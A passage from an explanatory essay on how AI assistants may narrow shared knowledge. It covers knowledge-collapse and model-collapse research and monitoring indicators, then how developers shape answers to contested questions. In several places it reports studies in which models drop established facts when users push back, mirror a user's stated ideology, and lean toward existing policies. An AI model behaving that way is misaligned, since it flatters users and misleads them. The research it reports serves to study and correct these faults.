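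These figures depend heavily on how much the AI source leaves out. A cut at 0.75 standard deviations removes more than 40% of the curve. When Peterson let the AI source cover two standard deviations, which removes only about 5%, the discount hardly mattered. Wright and colleagues measured a rise in output diversity, which suggests that newer models leave out less than older ones, although their score does not convert into standard deviations. Some omissions are still severe. When Peterson asked two small models to list twenty languages, 100 times each, Italian, with about 68 million speakers, came up 508 times, while sign languages, which about 72 million people use, came up once.

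The turnover of generations matters just as much. Without it, public knowledge lost its tails once and then stayed stable rather than collapsing, but turnover can make the losses compound. If everyone used only the AI source, the spread of knowledge would fall to roughly 42% of its original width in one generation. If the next generation took that narrower range for the whole, the spread would fall to about 17% of the original. Peterson also uses "generation" for the steps in a chain of AI use, which can form in days, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article that draws on Wikipedia pages edited with AI.

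People in the simulation preserved more rare knowledge when they quickly noticed that doing so benefited them. The simulation probably makes this too easy to notice, because it rewards them immediately for anything that improves public knowledge. A historian who spends a year in a neglected archive may wait a long time for recognition, or never get it.

### Accurate advice and the reason to learn

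The collapse Peterson describes requires an AI source with gaps. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a collapse that can happen because the AI's advice is good. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, from knowledge of one person's situation, such as how much financial risk she can take. A good decision needs both kinds. People often acquire them through the same effort, and the general knowledge they gain also helps others.

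*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a physician who works through a difficult diagnosis. Suppose the work takes effort worth 8 to her, benefits her patient by 10 and teaches other doctors something worth 5. She does it because 10 is more than 8. Then an AI recommendation gives the patient 6 of those 10 without any effort from her. The work would now add only 4 for the patient, so she stops, although that 4 plus the 5 for other doctors would still outweigh her effort. She is better off, but other doctors learn nothing from the case. If many doctors do the same, the AI system's advice also gets worse, since it draws on what doctors have learned.

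In the model, this process can end with no general knowledge left. Whether it does depends on how accurate the AI advice is, how strongly people cut their effort in response, and sometimes how much the community knew at the start. More accurate AI advice makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it, while better pooling of what people learn always helps. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also considered AI models that generate useful data without human effort, in which case the community keeps some general knowledge even in the worst case.

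*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* stresses that readers often overlook the model's condition about effort. A doctor who enjoys hard cases, or whose hospital requires her to explain her reasoning, may cut her effort very little. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every cohort in the model is identical and that generations never overlap. Real communities contain older people who learned before the new tools arrived and can still teach. They could slow a collapse, though this protection would weaken as they retire unless they train successors. The model comes from a theoretical working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it can show that such a collapse is possible but not how likely it is.

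### Counting the same opinion again and again

People may also become locked into a false belief because an AI system returns their own opinions to them as if they were new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with a group of people who repeatedly measure a quantity and consult an AI system. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes her earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The system then takes in her updated belief, and the cycle repeats.

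The outcome depends on the number of people, multiplied by the weight the system gives each person and the weight each person gives the system. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. If the product is 0.9, an opinion that enters the system counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times. The group is overconfident, but new measurements still lead it to the truth. If the product is 1.1, old opinions gain weight faster than new measurements accumulate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

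Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, because a large group can meet it even with very small weights. But they acknowledge that the weights probably shrink as the group grows. If the system gives each of 100 people a weight of one hundredth, the product equals the weight that people give the system. The group then gets locked in only if its members trust the system more than their own measurements. This may well be true of users who have no measurements of their own, such as most people who ask about monetary policy.

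The team also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people who consulted an authority about four controversial topics. The authority, played by the same model, knew only what the 100 believed. In every run, opinions gathered near one extreme. But the simulated people received no new outside evidence and had instructions on how far to trust the authority, so the result shows little about real users.

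Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version was released. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

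The paper calls this early-stage evidence and says the cause of the drops is unknown. A new version may attract different tasks, or answer in a way that changes what people ask next. Either could cause a drop even if the new version had learned nothing from its users, and the data cannot show whether it had. Developers could test whether a new version causes a drop by giving it to a random half of their users first.

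Retraining speed may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who learn from an AI system and from one another. In the model, some ways of weighting people's beliefs improve learning in a broad range of situations if the AI system updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates faster than a certain threshold.

### Models trained on model output

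Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023, and their 2024 paper made it widely known. They trained a small language model on text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. In one example, which Peterson reproduces, the models were asked to continue a passage about medieval church building. The first version wrote about architecture, with some errors, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

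Rare content can disappear by chance alone. Suppose a fact appears in 5 of 10,000 texts, and in each round a model writes 10,000 new texts that keep, on average, the fact's frequency from the round before. The fact has less than a 1% chance of vanishing in the first round. But the number of texts that mention it varies from round to round, and once it reaches zero it can't recover. After ten rounds, the fact has about a 42% chance of being gone. Real models are likely to lose it faster because they overproduce common content.

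Keeping human text in the training data changes this. If a developer replaces a tenth of the model's output with a random sample of the original texts each round, the fact has about a 39% chance of reappearing in any round after it has vanished. Peterson cites theoretical work in which human data preserved the original range under some conditions, and an experiment in which small amounts of AI-made images damaged an image model that then recovered poorly even when trained on real ones. The early experiments exaggerated the danger by discarding the human text, whereas Hodel and West expect model output to accumulate beside it on the real internet. Rylan Schaeffer and three co-authors complain of "multiple definitions & unrealistic assumptions" in the title of a position paper cited in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026). Sudden collapse like that in the jackrabbit example therefore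 seems unlikely if developers keep human text, but a slow loss of rare content is harder to rule out.

Hodel and West tested whether several models resist collapse better than one. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it up again for training. They measured how well each model predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, because it had the most data, but over ten rounds four models did best. With 16 models, performance started poorly and then improved. Larger models collapsed faster when alone. Adding 10% original text in each round slowed the collapse, but having several models helped more.

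Those models had 125 to 350 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Hodel and West assume for leading commercial systems. The experiment also measured how well models predict text, which is related to, but different from, the range of claims they make. The main lesson for developers is that testing after a single round can lead them to choose the wrong design.

A similar loop can run without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's answers collapse when it retrieves documents it wrote itself. For example, a chatbot's list of the best films might appear on a hundred websites, which the chatbot then finds and uses as sources when the next user asks. This loop can also run faster, because training a new model usually takes months and a new web page can enter a search index much sooner.

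### What happens to shared sources

People and models draw on many of the same sources, so a decline in those sources would affect both. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite research on two such sources. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found less activity and engagement with questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and strong evidence that people had turned to AI tools instead. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that people read and created fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

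The comparison between areas makes the Wikipedia finding more convincing. If people had lost interest in the site for other reasons, use should have fallen about as much in areas where ChatGPT is a poor substitute as in areas where it is a good one. The areas may differ in other ways, such as how often they are in the news, so the comparison doesn't rule out every other cause.

Even if AI caused all of the decline, the loss of knowledge could be much smaller than the loss of activity. Suppose 80 of every 100 questions on a programming site repeat old ones and the other 20 raise new problems. If people take 60 of the repeated questions to chatbots instead, the site loses 60% of its questions but still receives all the new problems. However, people who come to ask an old question may stay to answer a new one, so with fewer visitors, the new problems might get worse answers. Acemoglu, Kong and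 Ozdaglar say only that Stack Overflow now "arguably" generates less new knowledge. To measure the loss of knowledge, researchers would have to count new problems and good answers separately from total traffic.

Publishers face a similar change when a search engine answers a question on its own page. *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures* (Ozturkcan, 2026) gives the example of a student who looks up a health condition, sees a summary with no visible author, and has no need to click a link. The argument is conceptual, and "collapse" in the paper means that readers see fewer authors and follow fewer links, not that the whole system breaks down. The best way to measure how much readership publishers lose is to show the AI summary to a random half of users and compare their clicks with those of the other half.

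Fewer clicks do not always mean less knowledge. A site that only rewrites press releases can lose all its readers without depriving the community of an independent source. Losing a local newspaper that sends the only reporter to council meetings matters much more. Anyone who measures readership should count people and software separately, because programs that collect text for AI systems also load pages and can hide a fall in human visits.

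### Payment and credit for sources

Ozturkcan proposes that AI answers name their sources by default, draw on several sources and return some value to the people who produced the content. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model gives an economic reason for returning value. In the physician example, the diagnosis would benefit her patient by 4 more and other doctors by 5, but would cost her 8. A payment of between 4 and 5 for sharing what she learned would make the work worthwhile for her, and the other doctors would still gain.

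The payment has to reach people who might produce new knowledge. A licence fee for a newspaper's old articles rewards past work, and the owner can spend it on anything. Payment for each use would favour already popular sources and could narrow knowledge further. Volunteers who write for Wikipedia may care less about money than about readers and fellow editors, so links that bring people to the articles could encourage them more than payment would. Sensible contracts would reserve part of the money for new reporting, local-language sources or unanswered questions.

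### Labels on AI content

Labelling all AI-written text would let developers limit how much of it they use for training and let a search component avoid a model's own output. But Marchal and colleagues point out that current labelling systems cannot handle untagged AI content, and that using AI does not make content untrustworthy.

Labels can help identify copied text, but *RAG Collapse* identifies a more fundamental gap, which is that they miss copied ideas. If a journalist asks a chatbot for the best films of all time and then writes the article herself, no detector would flag it, even though the chatbot chose the films. Something similar happened before AI when writers all used Google's top results, although each copy took more work to produce. To detect copied ideas, an evaluator has to compare the claims themselves.

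### Several models in use

Theory and experiment give some support to using several AI models. In the theoretical model of Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, AI systems that each learn from one community or one topic reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one matter. Peter and colleagues studied answers about climate and found that specialised AI models can preserve a broader range of perspectives than general ones.

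But the models have to differ in what they know, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Qiu and colleagues argue that giving each user a personalised assistant does not solve the problem either, because it only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and a single person and her assistant can also become locked into a false belief. A library, a medical association or a regional archive could offer a useful alternative by building an assistant on its own sources, though the results may be weaker at first, as they were in Hodel and West's experiment.

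### Protected reference collections

Marchal and colleagues suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have selected and checked. Groups of libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them, locally and worldwide.

Such a collection would help most against model collapse. Developers could add its texts to each round of training, and evaluators could use it to check which rare facts a model has lost. It would also preserve a record if websites closed or filled up with AI text. Developers would benefit directly from a free supply of clean training data, so it is reasonable to expect them to help pay for the collection.

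An archive would do less to change people's habits. Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse includes information that still exists but that everyone considers not worth the expense or trouble of looking up, and even a perfect archive would not prevent that if nobody consulted it. An archive also would not replace the knowledge that doctors or programmers never produced because an AI answer was good enough.

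The proposal doesn't say who would choose the contents, and the selection could itself lock in mistaken views. If librarians had built such a collection in 1960, it might well have included Palmer's finding that no bacteria live in the human stomach. A collection should therefore keep earlier versions, credible minority views and the evidence for each claim, and outside researchers should be able to propose corrections. Smaller languages and oral traditions need separate budgets, because selecting texts by citation count would exclude most of them.

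### Limiting how good the advice is

The most drastic remedy comes from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model. As the MIT Stone Center summarises it, governments would impose a temporary moratorium on agentic AI until public knowledge had recovered, and then permanently cap the accuracy of AI advice. The cap would immediately make individual decisions worse, while its benefit would depend on how much people cut their effort. Hospitals seem unlikely to give patients deliberately less accurate recommendations because of a theoretical model.

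The same model also supports a much easier measure, which is to pool human knowledge better. In the model, this always helps. A software company could ask employees who solve a new problem with a chatbot to post the problem and the tested solution where others can find them. A hospital could publish the difficult cases in which its doctors overruled an AI recommendation, and report whether the doctors or the AI turned out to be right.

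### Indicators to track each year

An institution can start monitoring before anyone settles which of these models is correct. It should repeat the measurements every year, with the same questions and the same number of answers. The warning levels in the table are starting points, and each institution should set its own before it sees the results.

| Indicator | Reading that counts as a warning |
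|---|---|
| New problems and good answers that people post to shared sources | A fall for two years that is steeper in subjects where AI substitutes well |
| Human visits to original sources, and what those sources publish | Visits fall and the sources also produce less original work |
| Range of claims in AI answers, compared with a saved set of web pages | The score falls for two years while accuracy does not improve |
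| Share of known rare but valid claims that assistants mention | Rare claims disappear while common ones stay |
| Distinct ideas that people give without AI | A fall for two years in samples of the same size |
| Independent origins behind every ten citations | A steady fall, or more citations that lead back to AI text |
| Effective number of assistants in use | Below two, or falling for two years |
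| Time until a correction reaches AI answers and people's beliefs | Corrections take longer each year |

The institution can measure the range of claims with the Hill–Shannon score that Wright and colleagues applied to model answers. It should save the web pages it uses for comparison, because search results will change as search engines show more AI answers and websites publish more AI text. If it used new pages each time, and their range of claims narrowed as fast as the assistants' did, the gap between them would stay the same and the institution would miss the loss.

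The same formula gives the effective number of assistants. If three assistants have 70%, 20% and 10% of an organisation's use, they count as about 2.2 equally popular ones. This is an upper limit, since assistants that make the same mistakes add less diversity than independent ones would.

The test of rare claims needs a long list of claims that specialists have checked, so that the institution can draw a new random sample each year. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test. A fall from 40% to 34% could easily be due to chance with 200 claims, but would be unlikely to be with 1,000.

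The last indicator tests most directly for lock-in, where a belief survives evidence against it. An evaluator can take ten findings that researchers retracted or revised during the year and ask both the assistants and a sample of staff about them every month. Some delay is normal. It would be a warning sign if assistants kept repeating an old finding after the correction was easy to find, or if staff kept believing it after the assistants had changed their answers.

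A single measurement can't prove that knowledge is collapsing, because variety also falls when people learn something. Chemists dropped other formulas for water, for example, when they settled on H₂O. The institution should therefore ask specialists what new evidence could explain a loss of variety. If they can name none, and people are also contributing less to the shared sources, the institution has good reason to act without waiting for another year's figures. It could begin by paying people to work on the subjects where contributions have fallen most.

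## Setting how a model answers contested questions

The developer of a widely used assistant can cause or prevent a loss of variety in people's views, because it decides how the model answers contested questions. The developer has to work out what kind of disagreement a question involves, what a good answer looks like, and how to get the model to give one.

### Settled, open or a dispute about values

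One question often contains several kinds of disagreement. Suppose a user asks whether her country should build new nuclear power stations.

| Part of the question | Kind | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do they emit less carbon dioxide than coal-fired stations? | Settled | Says that they do |
| Will they cost less than wind, solar and storage in 2045? | Open on the evidence | Gives the main estimates and explains why they differ |
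| How much should a small risk of a serious accident count? | A dispute about values | Sets out the positions without choosing one |

If the model treats the first part like the third, it creates false balance, and the user wrongly concludes that experts disagree about emissions. Answering the second or third part as confidently as the first creates false certainty, and a user who reads that new stations "will be cheaper" has no reason to look at the estimates.

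A developer that worries about only one of these errors will probably commit the other. A model that must always present both sides would credit coal's defenders with an argument they don't have, while one that must follow expert opinion would have repeated Palmer's mistake about stomach bacteria. Developers can't avoid such mistakes entirely, but they can write down why they consider a question settled and what evidence would reopen it.

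The model also has to stick to the classification when a user objects. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that UNESCO and University College London found that popular models quickly abandoned established scientific facts, including climate facts, when users pushed back. The *EcoEval* benchmark gives separate scores for correcting climate misconceptions and for balance on climate policy. This is sensible because a single "balance" score would reward a model for abandoning facts.

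### Three ways to be pluralistic

Pluralistic alignment means designing models to serve people with different values and viewpoints. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms, which lead to very different answers to the question about nuclear power.

In the first form, called Overton pluralism, one answer covers the whole range of reasonable positions. The user reads the cases for and against new stations, and perhaps the case for keeping old ones open without building more. This suits someone who is still making up her mind. But somebody has to decide which positions count as reasonable, and giving each one a paragraph makes them look equally well supported. Because every user gets the same list, leaving out a good argument also affects all of them.

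A steerable model adopts a viewpoint the user chooses. She might ask for an anti-nuclear campaigner's best case to prepare for a debate. The result may be a caricature. When Kim, Chang and colleagues asked a model to write from a particular person's perspective, its supporting reasons were much less varied than people's own. The model may also adopt a viewpoint without being asked. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that models' answers about the environment shifted to mirror the ideology a user stated. A user who mentions her politics in passing may then receive her own opinion and mistake it for independent advice.

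A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would. If 50% of adults favour new stations, 30% oppose them and 20% are undecided, then of 1,000 people who ask, 500 would read an answer in favour, 300 an answer against and 200 an undecided one. A model that answered in favour 90% of the time, and gave each of the other two answers 5% of the time, would have to change 40% of its answers to match the public.

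Matching a model's answers to the distribution of public opinion is useful for simulating surveys, but it is a poor way to advise people. Each user sees one position and may not know that others exist. The model also repeats popular mistakes. If a fifth of the public believes that nuclear stations emit as much carbon dioxide as coal stations, a fifth of users would get that answer.

Models also estimate these distributions badly. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025), six models predicted the answers of 978 real survey respondents from their demographic profiles. The predictions were less diverse than the real answers. Models can also be out of date. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026), chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users from regions where such cars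 are common, but in almost every region they recommended them less often than people there buy them. The researchers suspect that old training data is the cause.

For most contested questions, the best default is for the model to present the range of reasonable positions, and to answer from a particular viewpoint, clearly labelled, when the user asks for one. Distributional answers are suited mainly to research and perhaps to brainstorming, where a group benefits if its members start with different ideas and then compare them.

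### What two companies have written down

Developers can put such choices into written principles. Two of the largest have published theirs, and they emphasise different things.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model. The model should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. Anthropic reasons that the model talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards one view could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company wants to maintain "healthy group epistemics" and avoid excessive dependence on AI or a "homogenization of views".

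By default, the model should discuss the arguments about a topic such as abortion without sharing any opinion of its own. But Anthropic considers it dishonest for the model to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. It also wants the model's confidence to follow the evidence, even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position. That could prevent some false certainty, but it relies on the model to judge when those bodies are wrong.

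OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec makes objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A model may infer a user's preferred tone from hints, but it should give her a different view of the facts only if she asks for one, so that she knows the answer has changed. If she only mentions her politics in passing, the model should not change its account of the facts. OpenAI also says that it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary. It argues that it would otherwise have to judge moral questions on everyone's behalf.

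Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers change the defaults. For example, a business that builds a debate-practice tool on Anthropic's model can turn off balanced perspectives. OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, through system messages (instructions the model receives before the user's conversation). The promise doesn't cover products that other companies build with its models, so people using those products can't assume that the published defaults apply.

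OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in how they address effects on groups. OpenAI protects a user's freedom to steer the model, but that freedom does little for a community if most of its members never use it. If ten million people each received the same accurate and objective answer, the range of arguments they know about would still shrink. Anthropic identifies this danger, although its document sets no measurable target for avoiding it. Anthropic does ask the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message when it judges whether a request is risky. A developer could use the same exercise to check for variety, by reading the answers that 1,000 users asking about homelessness would receive.

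Both companies say that their models may fall short of these documents, and OpenAI has released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, to find out where its models do so. The tests use only a few representative examples for each principle, too few to detect homogenization.

### Training and prompting for variety

Principles alone may not undo the narrowing that preference tuning causes, but the training itself can also be changed. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Jack Lanchantin and colleagues selected training pairs in which the preferred answer was both good and unusual, while the rejected one was worse and more common. They reported 74.6% more diversity in stories, with about the same quality as ordinary tuning. Sorensen and colleagues, in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), trained models on tasks with many valid answers, such as survey responses, and found that this often made the models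 easier to steer and brought their answers closer to the distribution of human answers.

A user or developer can also get more varied answers from a finished model by changing the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple prompt that asks for, say, five answers with a probability for each. Someone who asks for one joke tends to get the model's most typical joke, but if she asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical reply is a varied set. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and more capable models gained more.

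That increase may overstate the gain in ideas, because the researchers measured diversity in creative writing with embeddings, which can score new wording as new ideas. Kim, Chang and colleagues found with essays that simply asking for variety also has limits.

Users could also easily mistake the probabilities for the chance that each position is right. A model might put 60% on the case for new nuclear stations, 25% on the case against and 15% on a mixed position. At best, these figures show how often it would give each answer. An assistant could use them to vary which argument comes first, without showing them to the user.

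Training and prompts for variety should leave settled questions alone, so the classification has to come before the remedy.

### How companies and outsiders test even-handedness

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic compares pairs of requests that differ only in political side. One might ask for an essay on why the Democratic approach to health care is better, and the other for an essay on why the Republican approach is better. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well argued. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of them, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Developers have since replaced several of these models.

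This test measures symmetry. A model that refused both requests would be perfectly symmetrical, so Anthropic counts refusals separately. Symmetry can also conflict with accuracy. If the evidence strongly favours one side of a pair, two equally persuasive essays would create false balance.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades each answer for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and echoing a user's charged language. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. This figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, almost 10% of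 the political answers could be biased and the overall share would still be below 0.01%.

Both companies wrote their own tests and used AI models as graders. Outsiders can use human judges instead. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the slant people saw. Perceived slant matters for trust, but it can't be used to identify wrong answers, since people may also see a correct answer to a settled question as slanted.

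A test that measures only left-right bias can miss other biases. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets in Spain and Germany. The models differed mainly in how much they concentrated the money on a few programmes. Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, were the most similar. Their allocations for Spain correlated at 0.99, so a ministry that consulted both would have gained almost nothing from the second. GPT-4o and DeepSeek adapted poorly to the differences between the two countries.

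### A bias towards existing policies

Left-right tests would also miss a bias toward existing policies. The University of Waterloo's news release *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (October 2026) reported that chatbots approved of a plan 70% of the time if it already existed but only 34% if it was new. The study behind it is *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, in *Environmental Research Communications*.

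ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) uses 24 basic policy dilemmas in which cutting emissions conflicts with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. In one, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should stop during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the staffer asks instead whether to repeal an existing rule of this kind, the chatbot advises keeping it. Each dilemma appeared with every trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots responded to every version, producing 28,800 answers.

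The published figure of 7.5 is a ratio of odds, so Anthropocene Magazine misreads it in saying that the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. The models recommended existing plans about twice as often as new ones, 70% of the time compared with 34%. Those percentages give odds of 70 to 30 and 34 to 66, a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is presumably higher because it compares versions of the same dilemma, which usually gives a larger ratio than pooled percentages do. The bias toward existing plans is still large, and it appeared whether the existing policy helped or harmed the climate. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, so asking a second one would seldom have exposed the bias.

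Part of the effect may come from a habit of answering "no". In the turbine example, "no" keeps things as they are in both versions. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study of moral dilemmas in which models preferred inaction and also leaned towards "no", even when the question was reworded so that "yes" would have given the same advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, apparently about the same study, links the habit to fine-tuning. Researchers could separate this habit from a preference for keeping things as they are by asking half the time whether to keep a policy and half the time whether to repeal it.

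Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because change costs money and an old policy has at least survived in practice. In these dilemmas, however, changing the wording often reversed the advice even though the stated trade-off stayed the same. If many officials consult models with this bias, fewer of them will try the alternatives, and they will learn less about how well those work. Zollman's doctors likewise stopped learning about the new drug when they all went back to the old one.

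The researchers don't want developers to remove the bias everywhere, since caution is often useful, as in medical advice. Wynes suggests asking the chatbot to make the case for doing something new. An official could also ask the question twice, once with each option described as the existing policy, and treat the advice as unreliable if it changes. The evidence for the bias is weaker outside policy. The study found no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating, and the researchers call their result for electric cars tentative.

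### Loi's case for explicit rules about evidence

The published principles cover balance and honesty at length. The philosopher Michele Loi argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) that developers should also publish rules for how a model weighs evidence, judges sources and expresses confidence, in a form that others can challenge. Models already follow such rules in effect, but nobody has stated or defended them.

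Loi's example is how models treat the source of an argument. In an exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the strength of short policy arguments about Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. An argument for keeping the limit scored 0.65 without a source and 0.60 when the prompt attributed it to a leader of the Social Democrats, who usually favour public spending. The stated reason was that the position didn't fit the party. In another run, an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, on the grounds that his apparent change of mind made it more credible. A surprising source lowered one score and raised the other, and the model's explanations included no rule for when it should do either.

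In a larger preregistered study with 2,976 ratings, GPT-6 Sol scored a national-security argument 0.359 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the scores were almost equal, at 0.742 and 0.721. A general preference for Republicans would have raised both arguments' scores by about the same amount, so the effect depends on how the source relates to the content. The effect was small in GPT-4o. The study had no version without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the first score or the Republicans' name raised the second.

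People can't check most claims directly, so they have to treat the source as evidence. The obvious remedy, making models ignore sources, would discard that evidence. Loi calls this approach Platonic because it assumes that someone can certify correct reasoning from a privileged position. It works for a mathematical proof, which anyone competent can check line by line. But if an environmental group that has long opposed nuclear power admits that nuclear power has benefits, the group may lose supporters, which is some reason to believe the admission. Goldman's point about interests therefore also applies to speakers who argue against their own interests.

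Loi prefers what he calls a Liberal approach, which sets rules for inquiry without fixing its conclusions. His test for a rule is whether people who want to keep inquiry cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. From this he derives eight principles. They ask a model to:

- show its reasons
- give weight to statements that cost the speaker something
- answer challenges with reasons
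- revise its views for good reasons but not under mere pressure
- match its confidence to the evidence
- show where claims come from
- represent disagreements fairly
- give stable judgments when only the framing changes

Several of these would catch faults that researchers have already found. A model that abandons climate facts when a user objects fails the fourth, and one that reverses its advice on wind turbines probably fails the last. Loi also wants models to judge separately whether the source really made the argument, how credible the source is, and how good the argument is. A user could then accept that an argument is good but dispute that the source made it.

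Loi's approach makes compliance hard to check. He rejects setting detailed rules in advance because how much a person loses by speaking against their own side differs from case to case, so the model has to judge that loss each time. Two models could follow the same principles and reach different conclusions. That could be good for a community, because the models might not all make the same errors, but an auditor would find it hard to tell a legitimate difference from a bias. People will also disagree about which objections are reasonable. Loi leaves the design of auditable standards to future work and doesn't say how developers should train a model to follow the principles.

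The case for publishing the rules is stronger than the case for these eight in particular. A critic who thinks a model treats unexpected sources too harshly will struggle to make that case if the developer never said how the model should treat them. If the rule is published, the critic can argue that the model breaks it or that the rule is wrong. Published rules give critics something like Longino's shared standards, though her norm of uptake also requires the developer to change a rule when the objection is good.

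### Who may decide

On 23 July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality condition by disclosing the instructions they give the model, its specifications or its evaluations. A vendor whose contract is ended for breaking the rules may have to pay for removing the system.

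A government is entitled to set standards for the tools it buys, and the disclosure option could also help outside critics. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, so it takes a side in a political dispute while requiring neutrality. A later administration could keep the rest of the wording and replace the example. The order covers only federal purchases, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain two.

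The European Union has no general rule that AI models must be politically neutral. Its AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but a general assistant that answers questions about an election doesn't normally have that purpose. The Digital Services Act comes closer to protecting collective inquiry, because it requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse, elections and media pluralism. A chatbot falls under that duty only if it is, or is part of, a service the European Commission has designated.

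The strongest objection to letting states decide how models answer contested questions is that some use that power to censor. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* found that models developed in China refused to answer political questions substantially more often than models developed elsewhere. Democratic governments face a milder form of this temptation, because their own records are among the contested subjects.

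AI companies answer to customers and investors, and few voters have any say in their choices. Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* reports McGill University researchers' evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee. They estimated that 40% of Quebec voters had asked chatbots for election information. During the campaign, ChatGPT would recommend a party one day and decline to the next. The political scientist Aengus Bridgman told the committee that chatbots are in effect writing their own election rules. In the last three weeks, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from a hobby website built with AI and full of errors, which even a perfectly neutral model would have repeated. ChatGPT relied on the site mainly because almost all Quebec newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their content.

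Bridgman suggested that companies should have to meet higher standards for questions about elections, as they already do for some safety questions. A law could set such standards without prescribing political content. It might require companies to publish their rules on contested questions, announce changes before a campaign and keep old versions available for comparison. It could also give independent researchers enough access to test models with the same questions every week.

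Somebody has to decide which questions are settled, but no ministry or company should do so alone. For medical questions, a developer could rely on several professional bodies in different countries and publish their dissenting opinions. For disputes about values, it could ask panels of citizens with different politics whether each side would recognise its position in the answer. Such panels cost little compared with training a model, but the developer would have to let someone else choose their members.

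## Using AI in a group's deliberation

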